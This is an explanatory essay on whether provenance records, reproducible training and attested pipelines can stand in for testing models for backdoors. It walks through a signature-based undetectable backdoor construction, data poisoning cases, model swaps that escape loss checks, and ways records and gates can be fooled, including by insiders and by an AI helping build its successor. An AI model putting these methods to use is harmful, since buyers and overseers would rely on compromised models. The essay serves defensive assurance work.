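# Data provenance, reproducible training and attested pipelines as substitutes for testing AI models for backdoors

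## Backdoors, training runs and two kinds of evidence

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only when an input contains a trigger known to the planter, such as a phrase or a pattern of pixels. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier, which uses a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount to decide whether to approve the loan. The bank tests the classifier on applications it had kept back from the company and finds it as accurate as promised. But the company has planted a backdoor that lets anyone who knows the secret get a loan approved by changing a few of the least significant digits of the requested amount, whatever the rest of the form contains. The company could quietly sell this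 service to applicants. The accuracy test does not detect the backdoor because ordinary applications do not happen to carry the altered digits.

The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the first such attack on an image classifier to 2017, when researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and relabelled them as a class of their choice. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. Later experimenters used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. An attacker with enough access can also plant a backdoor without tampering with the data, by changing the structure of the network or editing the finished model directly.

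If the bank cannot settle the matter by testing, it might instead ask which data and code the company used to make the classifier, and who had access. Whether such evidence can replace tests matters to anyone who relies on a model that somebody else trained. Answering that question requires knowing what happens when a model is trained, and what a few cryptographic tools can and cannot prove.

### A training run, step by step

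A model consists of a fixed procedure and a very large set of numbers, the weights, which the procedure combines with an input to produce an output. Training is the search for good weights. Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because in *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data, code and intermediate stages along with the results.

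A training run begins with data, which for a language model is text. Software splits the text into tokens, each roughly the length of a short word. The main Olmo 3 dataset contains about 5.9 trillion tokens. The trainer also sets the order in which the model sees the data, since a different order gives different weights.

The trainer then draws the starting weights at random. Computers usually get random numbers from a program that expands one short number, the random seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always yields the same sequence, so anyone who knows the seed and the program can reproduce the starting weights and usually the shuffling of the data.

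The software now takes the data in batches. For each batch it computes the loss, a measure of how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones, and the gradient, which is the direction in which a change of the weights would raise the loss fastest. It moves the weights a small distance the opposite way. In its simplest form the rule is:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient on the current batch

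Here the learning rate is a number that sets the size of the step. Most trainers use an optimiser, a refinement of this rule that also keeps running averages of earlier gradients, which become part of the state of the run. Each application of the rule is one update. The smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion weights, used batches of about 4 million tokens and took about 1.4 million updates. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), which analyses the published stages, lists 1,413,814 as the last step of the first stage.

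The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment. If it also saves the optimiser's state, the trainer can restart from that point. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of language models for research, includes 386 of these full training states and the order of the data, and anyone can resume training from any of them. The weights after the last update are the final weights, which a customer receives.

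Large runs are more complicated than this outline. Pretraining the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model and completing the two shorter stages that followed took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, including restarts after crashes. Ettinger and colleagues planned its learning-rate schedule for 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped it at 5.5 trillion. They trained two versions of the middle stage in parallel and merged them, and they tried four learning rates in the first stage of fine-tuning. An accurate record of the run would have to include all of these decisions.

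A training recipe is everything that fixes a run: the data and their order, the code, the settings, the starting weights and the seed. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, treats the final weights as the nearly deterministic result of the settings, the seed and the sequence of data. They are not fully deterministic because runs on real hardware have small numerical differences. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) builds on this with a scheme in which the trainer gives a training transcript, made up of the recipe and the checkpoints, to a verifier, the party that checks the trainer's claims. The verifier then has to decide whether the transcript is genuine.

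### Hashes, Merkle trees, commitments and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in a common version. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two different files that share one. A verifier who keeps the hash of a large dataset can therefore check later whether a copy exactly matches the original.

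A Merkle tree does the same for many files at once. The software hashes each file, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. A change to any file changes the root. A trainer can prove that a file belongs to the tree by supplying only that file and the neighbouring hash at each level on the way up to the root, which for a million files means 20 hashes.

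A commitment binds a party to data without revealing them. The party publishes a hash of the data mixed with a random number, which prevents outsiders from guessing the data and checking the guess against the hash. After that, the party cannot swap the data unnoticed. The commitment's value depends on when it is made. Under *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking training runs, the trainer collects the checkpoints from each pass over the data into a Merkle tree and records the root on a public ledger before a random draw determines which parts of the run the verifier will examine.

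A digital signature ties a message to a person or organisation. The signer uses a secret key to compute a short string, the signature, from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message. Without the secret key, it is infeasible to produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing valid signatures on many others. In the scheme from *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), the trainer puts the starting weights, hashes of the training data and a description of the procedure into a hash tree and signs the root. A verifier can then confirm who vouched for the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record was true when it was signed.

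### Why testing leaves the question open

If a fraction *p* of the inputs a tester might draw contain the trigger, *N* random tests will include at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is roughly *Np* when *Np* is small. An accidental fault that affects one input in ten thousand will almost certainly turn up in a hundred thousand random tests, but someone planting a backdoor can choose a trigger that makes *p* extremely small.

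Goldwasser and colleagues use a checksum to build a backdoor that tests are very unlikely to find. The planter divides the numbers that make up an input into *n* groups and picks a secret string of *n* bits, one for each group. Each bit sets whether its group must contain an odd or even number of non-negative numbers, and the backdoor activates only if every group meets its condition. For any given input, the chance of this is 2^−*n*. Yet the planter can make any input activate the backdoor by flipping the sign of at most one number in each group. With *n* = 128, a billion billion tests would have a probability below 10^−20 of finding the trigger.

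The checksum's secret string is stored inside the network, so anyone who takes the network apart or collects enough triggered inputs can learn it and use it. Replacing the checksum with a digital signature fixes this defect.

1. The planter takes a working model *h*, which may be one that somebody else trained honestly.
2. The planter generates a secret signing key and a public verification key.
3. The planter treats each input as having three parts: the main content *w*, one bit *y* that can encode a desired decision, and a space *σ* with room for a signature of *n* bits.
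4. Next to *h* the planter adds a circuit that contains the verification key and checks whether *σ* is a valid signature on *w* and *y*. Neural networks can compute any circuit of this kind, so the addition can itself consist of network layers.
5. A switch at the output joins the two. If the signature is valid, the combined model *h′* returns the decision encoded in *y*. Otherwise it returns whatever *h* returns.
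6. To use the backdoor, the planter takes an input, sets *y*, signs *w* and *y* with the secret key, and writes the signature into *σ*. At most *n* + 1 bits of the input change.

*h* and *h′* can disagree only on inputs where *σ* is a valid signature. To find such an input, a tester would have to forge a signature, which is computationally infeasible even if the tester chooses each test based on earlier answers. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property black-box undetectability, meaning that no efficient algorithm that can only submit inputs and read outputs has more than a negligible chance of telling the two models apart. The trigger also differs from one input to the next, so an applicant who buys one doctored loan form cannot use it to doctor another. Methods that try to reconstruct a trigger from the model therefore have no fixed pattern to find, though according to NIST they generally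 assume one.

A tester who has all the weights, and therefore the verification key, still cannot find an input on which the models differ. Such a tester may well notice that the network contains a signature checker, as Goldwasser and colleagues concede. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a backdoor hidden in a network's random numbers, which that kind of inspection also misses. Further training may not remove a backdoor either, because whoever plants it can rewrite any network so that ordinary gradient updates leave the network unchanged.

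The argument's only cryptographic assumption is that unforgeable signature schemes exist. They do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and nearly all modern cryptography assumes that there are. Particular schemes do fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens a signature scheme called HAWK. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. These weaknesses don't help the tester, because whoever plants the backdoor can use any scheme that is still secure. If there were no one-way functions, the backdoor would fail, but so would the signatures and commitments that an honest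 trainer uses to document a run.

The input must also be longer than *n* + 1 bits, and signatures usually run to several hundred bits or more. An image or a long document has plenty of room for one, but a loan form with five short fields would have little, so the bank is better taken as an illustration than as the most likely victim.

All of this proves what somebody could build, not that any model in use has such a backdoor. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) extends the idea to image classifiers by hiding the message and signature in the picture, but only in the laboratory. The real attacks on training that NIST lists are much cruder. They include the corruption of Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 and attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and they relied on systems that kept learning from outsiders after release. NIST considers backdoors of this kind hard to plant in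 practice, because the attacker needs control over the training process. That is some reassurance when the trainer is honest and the threat comes from outsiders, but it doesn't help the bank, whose supplier has complete control. The absence of known cases is also weak evidence of safety, because a competent attacker would leave testers nothing to find.

### Product evidence and process evidence

Engineers who certify safety-critical software have long distinguished between evidence about a finished program and evidence about how its makers developed it. Some in that field have pushed for more reliance on evidence about the program itself. *Software Safety Arguments* proposes a product-based framework partly because software from an approved process did not always reach the required level of assurance. Backdoors are a reason to rely more on evidence about the development process, because examining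 the finished model does not give enough assurance that it has none.

Product evidence comes from testing or inspecting the finished model. Examples are the bank's accuracy test on held-back applications and a search through the weights for signs of a trigger. Process evidence concerns how the model was made: its data, its code, the computation and the people with access. Examples are a signed hash tree of the training data and starting weights, and a verifier's recomputation of the updates between two checkpoints. In the bank's case, a verifier who recomputed the whole run from a clean recipe would get *h*, and could compare it with the network the company delivered to see that they differ.

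## The argument from a trusted process to a trusted model

Recomputing the loan classifier exposes the company's backdoor only if the recipe is clean. If the company had put the backdoor into the recipe, for instance by relabelling a few applications in the training data, the bank's own run would reproduce it and the two networks would match. To get from facts about how the company made the model to the conclusion that the model is safe, the bank needs five premises:

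1. The declared recipe contains nothing planted.
2. The declared recipe is complete, so it leaves out no input to training.
3. The run was faithful: the trainer executed the declared recipe and nothing else.
4. The delivered weights are the output of that run.
5. A faithful run of a clean, complete recipe yields no backdoor that anyone can use.

Together, these five premises imply that the delivered model has no backdoor that anyone can use, and the argument needs all of them. The first four concern what particular people did on a particular occasion, and a verifier can look for evidence of that. The fifth is a general claim about training.

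### How the argument fails without each premise

In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model on those repositories, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails, as Banerjee and Aarne recount in *AI Integrity* (2026). Even if DeepSeek had declared its whole training recipe, followed it exactly and released the resulting weights, the model would still have had the backdoor, because the recipe included the malicious text. Banerjee and Aarne also cite experiments by Anthropic researchers in which just 250 documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion weights.

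A recipe can also be clean but incomplete. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a backdoor for random Fourier features, a method that converts each input into a list of randomly chosen wave functions and trains only the step that combines them. The planter runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient test can distinguish the result from a clean model, even with access to the network, the data and the random numbers. So if the recipe requires only that the starting values be drawn at random, an inspector cannot tell that the planter hasn't followed it. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar proof for networks with a single hidden layer, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the method to modern transformer and convolutional networks. A recipe may also leave unspecified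 which compiler turns the training code into a program, and a compromised compiler can insert its own instructions.

A run is unfaithful if it departs from something the recipe specified, whereas an incomplete recipe leaves that thing unspecified. Suppose the company declares a clean recipe and fixes every random number in it. It follows the recipe for most of the run, then mixes a few hundred doctored loan applications into the last batches. The bank would find nothing wrong by studying the recipe, because the doctored applications aren't in it.

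Or suppose that the company trains *h* faithfully, adds the signature checker afterwards and delivers *h′*. Every record of the training run is true, but the bank has received a different model. Banerjee and Aarne call the replacement of legitimate weights with poisoned ones a model swap, and recommend that developers sign checkpoints and compare checksums of the weights at each stage. They worry less about direct edits to the weights, since a developer who compares the model's loss with the values logged during training would notice a sudden jump. That check would catch the crude damage they have in mind, such as setting weights to zero or adding noise, but it would miss *h′*, whose loss would look normal because it gives the same output as *h* on every input that a tester can feasibly find. Only a comparison of the weights would show the change.

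The last premise can fail without any wrongdoing, because a trigger can partly work, or arise altogether, without a planter. Honestly trained classifiers have adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to change the output. In the formal definition that Goldwasser and colleagues use, activating a backdoor means turning an input into a nearby one that the model classifies differently, so a backdoored input can itself be an adversarial example. The planter also has a key that produces such inputs on demand, while everyone else has to search for them. In one experiment in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, which used images of blood cells, the trigger moved 90% of the images in one class to the planter's chosen class when the network had the backdoor, and 49% when it did not.

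How strong a claim the last premise makes depends on what "nothing planted" means. Banerjee and Aarne describe recent work on "inductive backdoors", in which a model acquires both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising from data that contain neither. If an auditor takes "nothing planted" to mean that no file shows a trigger, such data would pass as clean and the argument would fail at premise 5. If the auditor takes it to mean that nobody chose any of the data in order to create a trigger, the data correctly fail premise 1, but the auditor has to establish people's intentions, which no inspection of the files can do.

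### Four adversaries

What a verifier needs to check depends on whom the verifier distrusts.

| Adversary | What the adversary controls | Premises open to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who poisons public data | Some of the material that the trainer collects | 1 |
| Dishonest contractor or cloud provider | The machines, and for a contractor often the recipe too | 2, 3 and 4; also 1 if the contractor chooses the data |
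| Insider | Whatever the job gives access to | Any of 1 to 4, often only one or two |
| The developer itself | The recipe, the run, the weights and the records | 1 to 4, along with the evidence for them |

Premise 5 is not in the table because nobody can make it false by misconduct. If it is false, anyone who can query the model may be able to exploit that.

Banerjee and Aarne describe poisoning of public data as "spray and pray", since an outside attacker cannot know whether the poisoned text will pass the developer's filters, end up in the training data or have the intended effect. An outsider who steals an employee's password counts as an insider for the purposes of the argument. Their report opens with a fictional case that combines inside knowledge with poisoning of public data. Foreign spies break into a developer's systems to learn how its filters work, then flood public repositories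 with text that will pass them.

How a contractor can cheat depends on what the customer is buying. If the bank writes the recipe itself and only rents computers, the provider can cheat in the execution, in the delivery and in anything the recipe leaves to the machine, such as the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that formal methods for verifying outsourced computation could deal with this case, though with considerable overhead for the provider. The more serious drawback, they say, is that these methods cover only a supplier of computing power. A bank that hires a company for its expertise lets the company decide which data to use and how to build the network. Proof that the company ran its own recipe correctly does not show that the recipe was clean, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

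An insider's opportunities depend on their job. Someone who prepares data can plant something in the recipe, someone who launches runs can depart from it, and someone with write access to the stored weights can replace them. Banerjee and Aarne consider the later stages of training especially exposed. The data for these stages come mostly from private sources, and developers who expect attacks through the public web may vet their own material less strictly. An insider can also read the filters and then write something to evade them. Most insiders have to get past colleagues, access controls and logs, so records that other people keep can expose them. Executives are harder to catch because they can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. An AI system that helps to build its successor also has an insider's access.

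When the developer is the adversary, its own records are weak evidence without outside checks. Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud as an example of what company leaders do when nobody can hold them to account. The fraud also resembles a backdoor, because the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only then, so the cars passed.

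### Process and product evidence in aviation

Civil aviation ran into the limits of testing decades before the first large language models, though its concern was accidental faults. Regulators want any single failure that could destroy an aircraft to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives one derivation of this figure. A hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about 10^7 hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 such failures. For none of them to be expected in the fleet's lifetime, each must have a rate of about 10^−9 per hour.

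In 1993 two papers worked out what it would take to demonstrate such a rate by testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a failure probability of 10^−9 on a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is

10 hours / 10^−9 = 10^10 hours

or about 1.14 million years. Testing *n* copies at once divides the expected wait for the first failure by *n*, so even 10,000 copies would have to run for 114 years. And a single failure is too little to estimate a rate with any confidence.

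Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked instead what an observer should believe after a test without failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the program and sees it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After a thousand hours without failure, a program therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand without failure. To expect a billion hours with the same confidence, the observer must either watch for a billion hours or have other strong reasons to trust the program. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether the development process could supply those reasons. Suppose a method has produced *n* satisfactory programs in *n* attempts, and each attempt has the same unknown chance of success. An observer with no earlier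 opinion should then put the chance that the next program will be satisfactory at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, the chance that the next program will be unsatisfactory is still 1 in 12, far higher than one in a billion.

The industry had already given up on numerical proof. Its 1985 guidelines for airborne software, DO-178A, set no numerical limit on software errors, on the ground that no available method of estimating them deserved enough confidence. In the next version, DO-178B, published in 1992, Rushby counts 66 objectives for the most critical software and 28 for the least critical software that has any. They include plans, reviews, tests, documentation and a trail from each requirement to its code and tests. Rushby's *Scientific Certification* sums up the attitude as "we'll show how hard we've tried". Since nobody can measure the failure rate, developers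 must give more evidence of careful development when a failure would be more dangerous.

Littlewood and Strigini thought this fell far short of what the safety requirement demanded, and others have made the objection more general. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) accepts that a better process can lead to better software, but finds the correlation too weak to count as evidence that a given program is dependable. Factory engineers can judge a process by sampling its output because it makes thousands of identical items, but software teams rarely make the same thing twice, and even an organisation with the best process can produce a seriously flawed program. Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, cites a radiotherapy machine, certified by US regulators, that gave patients in Panama fatal overdoses in 2001. He wants developers to argue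 directly that a system has the properties that matter, instead of showing that they followed approved practices. Two decades after their first paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, still could not agree on what compliance implies about a system's reliability.

Defenders of DO-178B can cite Rushby's report that, as of 2011, investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error. That record ended with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The crashes fit a pattern that Rushby had already noticed, in which failures of flight software come from bad requirements and almost never from programming mistakes. The process was good at making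 the program match its specification but weaker at making sure the specification was right. Similarly, a training run that follows a poisoned recipe exactly will still produce a compromised model. Rushby also suspects that some of the earlier success came from the industry's experience and safety culture more than from the guidelines.

Rushby's theoretical defence of process evidence, which builds on work by Littlewood, Strigini and others, asks how likely the software is to be perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. In simplified form:

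P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect, which sets the first factor to 1, and require enough random testing to bring the second, the chance that imperfect software fails, below about one in a thousand. Aviation regulators assume that imperfect software will fail, which sets the second factor to 1, and rely on the development process to make the chance of imperfection small. Rushby doubts that the process brings that chance down to 10^−9. Known incidents, and the heavy testing that aircraft undergo anyway, suggest that the process may only bring it down to about 10^−4.

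Another reply is that some facts about a product are facts about its history. The National Research Council accepts this in the same report that calls the general correlation too weak. It argues that any case for a dependable system must appeal to the process to show that the software in use is the software that engineers tested. Rushby likewise defends process records as the way to know that a particular version of the code passed particular tests. The objection about weak correlation applies to a certificate of good practice, which describes a company's work in general, but not to a log of the files that went into one program, because the log is evidence about that program.

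Such a log can establish more about a trained model than about ordinary software. Repeating a complete training recipe gives nearly the same weights, whereas two teams that follow the same development standard will write different programs because people make the design decisions. A verifier can therefore test the trainer's account by repeating the run, much as reproducible builds let outsiders recompile published source code and compare the result with the released program.

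### When someone may forge the evidence

Safety engineers mostly assume that everyone involved wants the system to be safe. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, asks what regulators should make of expensive safety analyses that so often turn out wrong, and says the topic is "not about human wickedness". Backdoors do involve deliberate wrongdoing, so the evidence has to be reliable even when the person supplying it is trying to deceive the verifier, and several of aviation's methods don't meet that requirement.

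A good track record is much weaker evidence when the contractor may be dishonest. After *n* clean models, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) is a modest estimate of the chance that the next one is clean, but it assumes that each project has the same chance of going wrong. A dishonest contractor can deliver twenty clean models to build a reputation, then put a backdoor in the twenty-first, when the customer is worth attacking.

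With backdoors, testing also stops making up for weaknesses in the process. The second of the two probabilities Rushby multiplies is the chance that an imperfect program fails on a random demand. But whoever holds a backdoor's trigger can make the model misbehave at will, so this probability is 1 however many random tests the model has passed. The product is then the probability that the model contains a backdoor. If Rushby's estimate is right, the process evidence of a mature industry, whose engineers were trying to get things right, reduced the comparable probability for accidental flaws only to about one in ten thousand.

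Oversight is another difficulty. In the United States, manufacturers' own engineers, approved by the Federal Aviation Administration, do much of the checking under DO-178B. Rushby acknowledges that this can look like a conflict of interest, but argues that these engineers know the system better than outside reviewers would. That knowledge helps them catch honest mistakes, but if a manufacturer wanted to hide something, the checking would still depend on its own employees.

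Methods that add up evidence are also unsuitable. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) proposes scoring each development activity, such as documenting the dataset, and combining the scores for four processes into a weighted sum. This means excellent documentation can offset weak verification. That may be acceptable for accidental faults in low-stakes systems, but someone planting a backdoor needs only one premise of the argument to be false. For example, a signed history of every training file does not protect against someone replacing the weights after training.

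Doubts about the premises also accumulate. If the doubts are independent, a verifier who is 95% sure of each of the five premises should be only about 77% sure that all of them hold. Even that may be too optimistic, because someone planting a backdoor can target the premise they know the verifier has checked least.

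## Records of where data and models came from

The bank could start by asking the company for provenance records, which are signed statements of where a dataset or model came from and what was done to it. Software companies already keep such records for ordinary programs, and several groups have adapted them to models. The records mainly support premise 4, that the delivered weights are the output of the declared run.

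### One dataset from collection to release

Suppose the company buys a million old loan applications from a data broker, removes the incomplete ones, trains the classifier on the rest and uploads it to a model hub, a website that distributes models. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) sets out record formats for most of these steps. It is a draft for the internet standards body IETF and expired in October 2026.

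The broker hashes every application, builds a Merkle tree from the hashes, and signs a short file containing the root, the number of documents, their licences and the date.

Filtering produces a new file with a new hash, which the broker's signature doesn't cover. The company therefore needs its own record that identifies the broker's set by its hash and names the filtering program. C2PA, an industry coalition best known for labelling the origin of photographs and videos, calls inputs like the broker's set "ingredients" in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. Dataset files usually have no room for an embedded record, so C2PA puts it in a separate file alongside.

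After training, the company hashes the weights, layer by layer if the model is large. It then signs a record containing this hash and the hash of the training-data record, to link the weights to the data. C2PA suggests treating checkpoints the same way, listing the previous checkpoint and the training data as the ingredients of each.

For the release, the company lists the model's files and their hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. Attackers can steal a long-lived signing key, so many software projects use Sigstore, which issues short-lived keys tied to an identity the signer already has. As *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains, verification also relies on a public log called Rekor. The log is an append-only Merkle tree. If the company later removed an entry or added a backdated one, the tree's root would no longer match the one others had saved.

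*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, describes the buyer's role. The bank first decides whose signatures it will accept. It then checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files it has received and compares the hashes with those in the manifest, rejecting the model if any differ. It should do this after downloading the model and again just before loading it. To trace the model's origins further back, the bank follows the hash in the model's record to the training-data record, and from there to the broker's record, checking a signature at each step.

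### What the main formats record

in-toto supplies the general form. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), an in-toto statement has one or more subjects, a type of claim, and the claim itself. The subjects are usually files, identified by their hashes. SLSA, a set of security levels for software, uses this form to describe how a program was built: who or what ran the build, and with which instructions, parameters, environment variables and dependencies. For a model, the equivalent of the build is the training run.

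The model signing format from OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, has a narrower purpose. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to verify that a model is authentic and that nobody has tampered with it. The format puts the hashes of all the model's files into one in-toto statement under one signature, because signing each file separately would make it easier for the files to become inconsistent with one another.

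A bill of materials is a list of components. The two main standards, CycloneDX and SPDX, began with ordinary software and now also cover models, datasets, frameworks and settings. If a component turns out to be faulty, a buyer can find out which products contain it. *Agentic process evidence* points out that such a list describes what is in a product, not how it was made. In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues criticize both standards for not cryptographically tying a dataset to the weights trained on it. A bill could therefore list a clean dataset beside a model that the company trained on something else. Their format adds signed links between data, code, settings and weights.

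C2PA's format goes beyond a list of files by allowing separate records for the training and test portions of a dataset, and even for the small batches used in training. The reason C2PA gives is that an attacker can poison a model by changing the order of the data.

### What a valid record proves

CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claim about a model. An integrity claim gives the model's hash, a provenance claim identifies the process and inputs that produced it, and a property claim gives some other fact, such as a test score. CoSAI's template for each kind ends with "as attested by identity A". A valid signature therefore shows who made the claim, which files it covers, and that neither the claim nor the files have changed since, but not that the claim is true or the files are harmless.

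Sharif's format for training data has a field called "poison_screening", with entries for the screening method, the date and the number of documents flagged, which is zero in the sample record. The company fills in this field itself, so its signature proves only that it reported finding nothing.

CoSAI says that buyers can stop trusting anyone who makes false claims. That deters lying when the truth is likely to come out. It is a much weaker deterrent against planting a backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues describe, because the company that plants it can expect its customers never to find it.

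How well signatures support premise 4 depends on who might swap the model. Suppose that training produced the clean classifier *h* and the bank received the backdoored *h′*:

- If the hub or a hacker made the switch after the company signed *h*, the hashes won't match and the bank will notice.
- If an employee made it between the end of training and the release, a signature made at release will cover *h′* and look perfectly valid. A signature made by the training system as soon as the run ended would expose the switch. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible for this reason, and again at publication.
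- If the company made it, the company can sign *h′* and write a record to match.

So a signature protects the bank against everyone except those who control the signing key. But signing commits even a dishonest company to one account of the training run. A verifier who later obtains the files can check that they are the ones the company named, and then repeat the training. If someone discovers that a public dataset was poisoned, buyers can look up which models were trained on it.

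### Taking the signature out of the trainer's hands

Having someone other than the trainer write the records can make them more credible. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a training platform that does this. A developer uploads data, a starting model and settings. The platform trains the model in a locked-down container, hashes all inputs and outputs, and signs an in-toto record and a CycloneDX bill of materials with its own key. Producing the bill of materials took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether training took 13 seconds or almost four minutes.

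Developers cannot run their own code on the platform, since that code could falsify the record, and the prototype supports only a few approved types of classification and regression. It might support a loan classifier but not a new language model. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that the platform would accept a poisoned dataset in a valid format. The bank must also trust whoever runs the platform.

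Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, try to remove the need to trust the platform's operator. Their system, developed at Intel Labs, works as follows:

1. A program on the cloud provider's machines hashes each dataset or model that enters a stage of the work and has it checked against known good values in a transparency log.
2. The stage runs inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area that the machine's operator cannot read or alter.
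3. When the stage ends, the program writes a record with the hashes of the inputs and outputs, the settings and the state of the system. It signs this with a key generated inside the isolated area.
4. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so the records form a chain.
5. The program submits the record, in C2PA's format, to a modified version of Rekor, which accepts it only if the signatures and hardware measurements are valid.

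A verifier then checks that the expected parties signed the records, that the hardware reports show the expected software, and that the chain is intact as far back as the verifier's policy requires.

In Atlas's threat model, cloud providers, hubs and the producers of data and models may be dishonest and may work together. The log's operators, the verifiers and the model's users are trusted, as are the hardware and the cryptography. Physical attacks and attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing are out of scope. Spoczynski and colleagues tested a prototype by fine-tuning BERT, a small language model from 2018, and a model that ranks search results. In tests they describe as preliminary, training took less than 8% longer. Neither job resembles a run on a thousand processors, and the prototype relied on a security feature of Intel's central processors. Support for graphics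 chips, which do most large-scale training, was still limited at the time.

Atlas makes it much harder for a cloud provider to depart from the training recipe or swap the resulting model, but it is less useful when the recipe itself is bad. Atlas compares each dataset with the version its producer registered, so if the company relabelled some loan applications before registering the data, the poisoned dataset would pass the check.

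### Gates that check the records

Records only help if someone refuses models that lack them. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a "promotion gate", a checkpoint that every model, dataset or software package must pass before an organisation trains on it, fine-tunes it or deploys it.

The gate uses two sets of claims. Training claims cover the data, code, software environment, settings, random seeds, processor type and output hashes. They are in-toto statements signed through Sigstore and tied to the artifact's hash. Release claims, packaged as a CycloneDX bill of materials, cover the file format, any embedded code, the results of malware scans and basic tests, and the permissions the model needs. The gate checks the evidence, scans the files, and allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact.

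Tan and colleagues give the example of a team that downloads an unsigned model from a public hub, in a file format that allows code to run when the model loads. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing, so that the team can convert the file to a safer format or obtain a signature. If the organisation also has a sandbox, it can load the model there, and could block it if loading triggers an unexpected attempt to contact the network.

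This design is meant to guard against compromised packages, malicious files on hubs, and forged or missing records. It assumes that the organisation running the gate can enforce its decisions. Because it does not assume that every supplier provides trustworthy records, a missing signature leads to quarantine rather than automatic refusal. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that subtle backdoors can escape static checks. They plan to measure delays and false alarms, but their four-page paper reports no measurements.

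In *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) built and measured a gate for a somewhat different purpose. It checks signed results of tests for properties such as fairness and privacy, and decides whether an old result still applies to a new version of a model. They tried nine manipulations, such as editing a failed result after signing, reusing a result from another deployment, and having the model's own team sign its test. A gate that released a model when all the scheduled tests had passed stopped one of the nine. A gate that checked for valid signatures, but not who had signed or for which version, stopped three. The full gate stopped eight and took about 42 microseconds per record.

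The ninth got past every gate. Someone had changed the definition of the groups that the fairness test compares, but the test's list of inputs didn't include that definition. All the listed inputs were unchanged, so the old result still looked valid. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also assume that authorised signers report honestly and keep their keys safe. Their gate can therefore catch a team within a company when the team is careless or skips steps, but not a company whose authorised signers lie.

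### How widely developers use the records

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to CoSAI. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's model hub, that signs models automatically during upload. A signature made during upload shows only what somebody uploaded, which may differ from what training produced.

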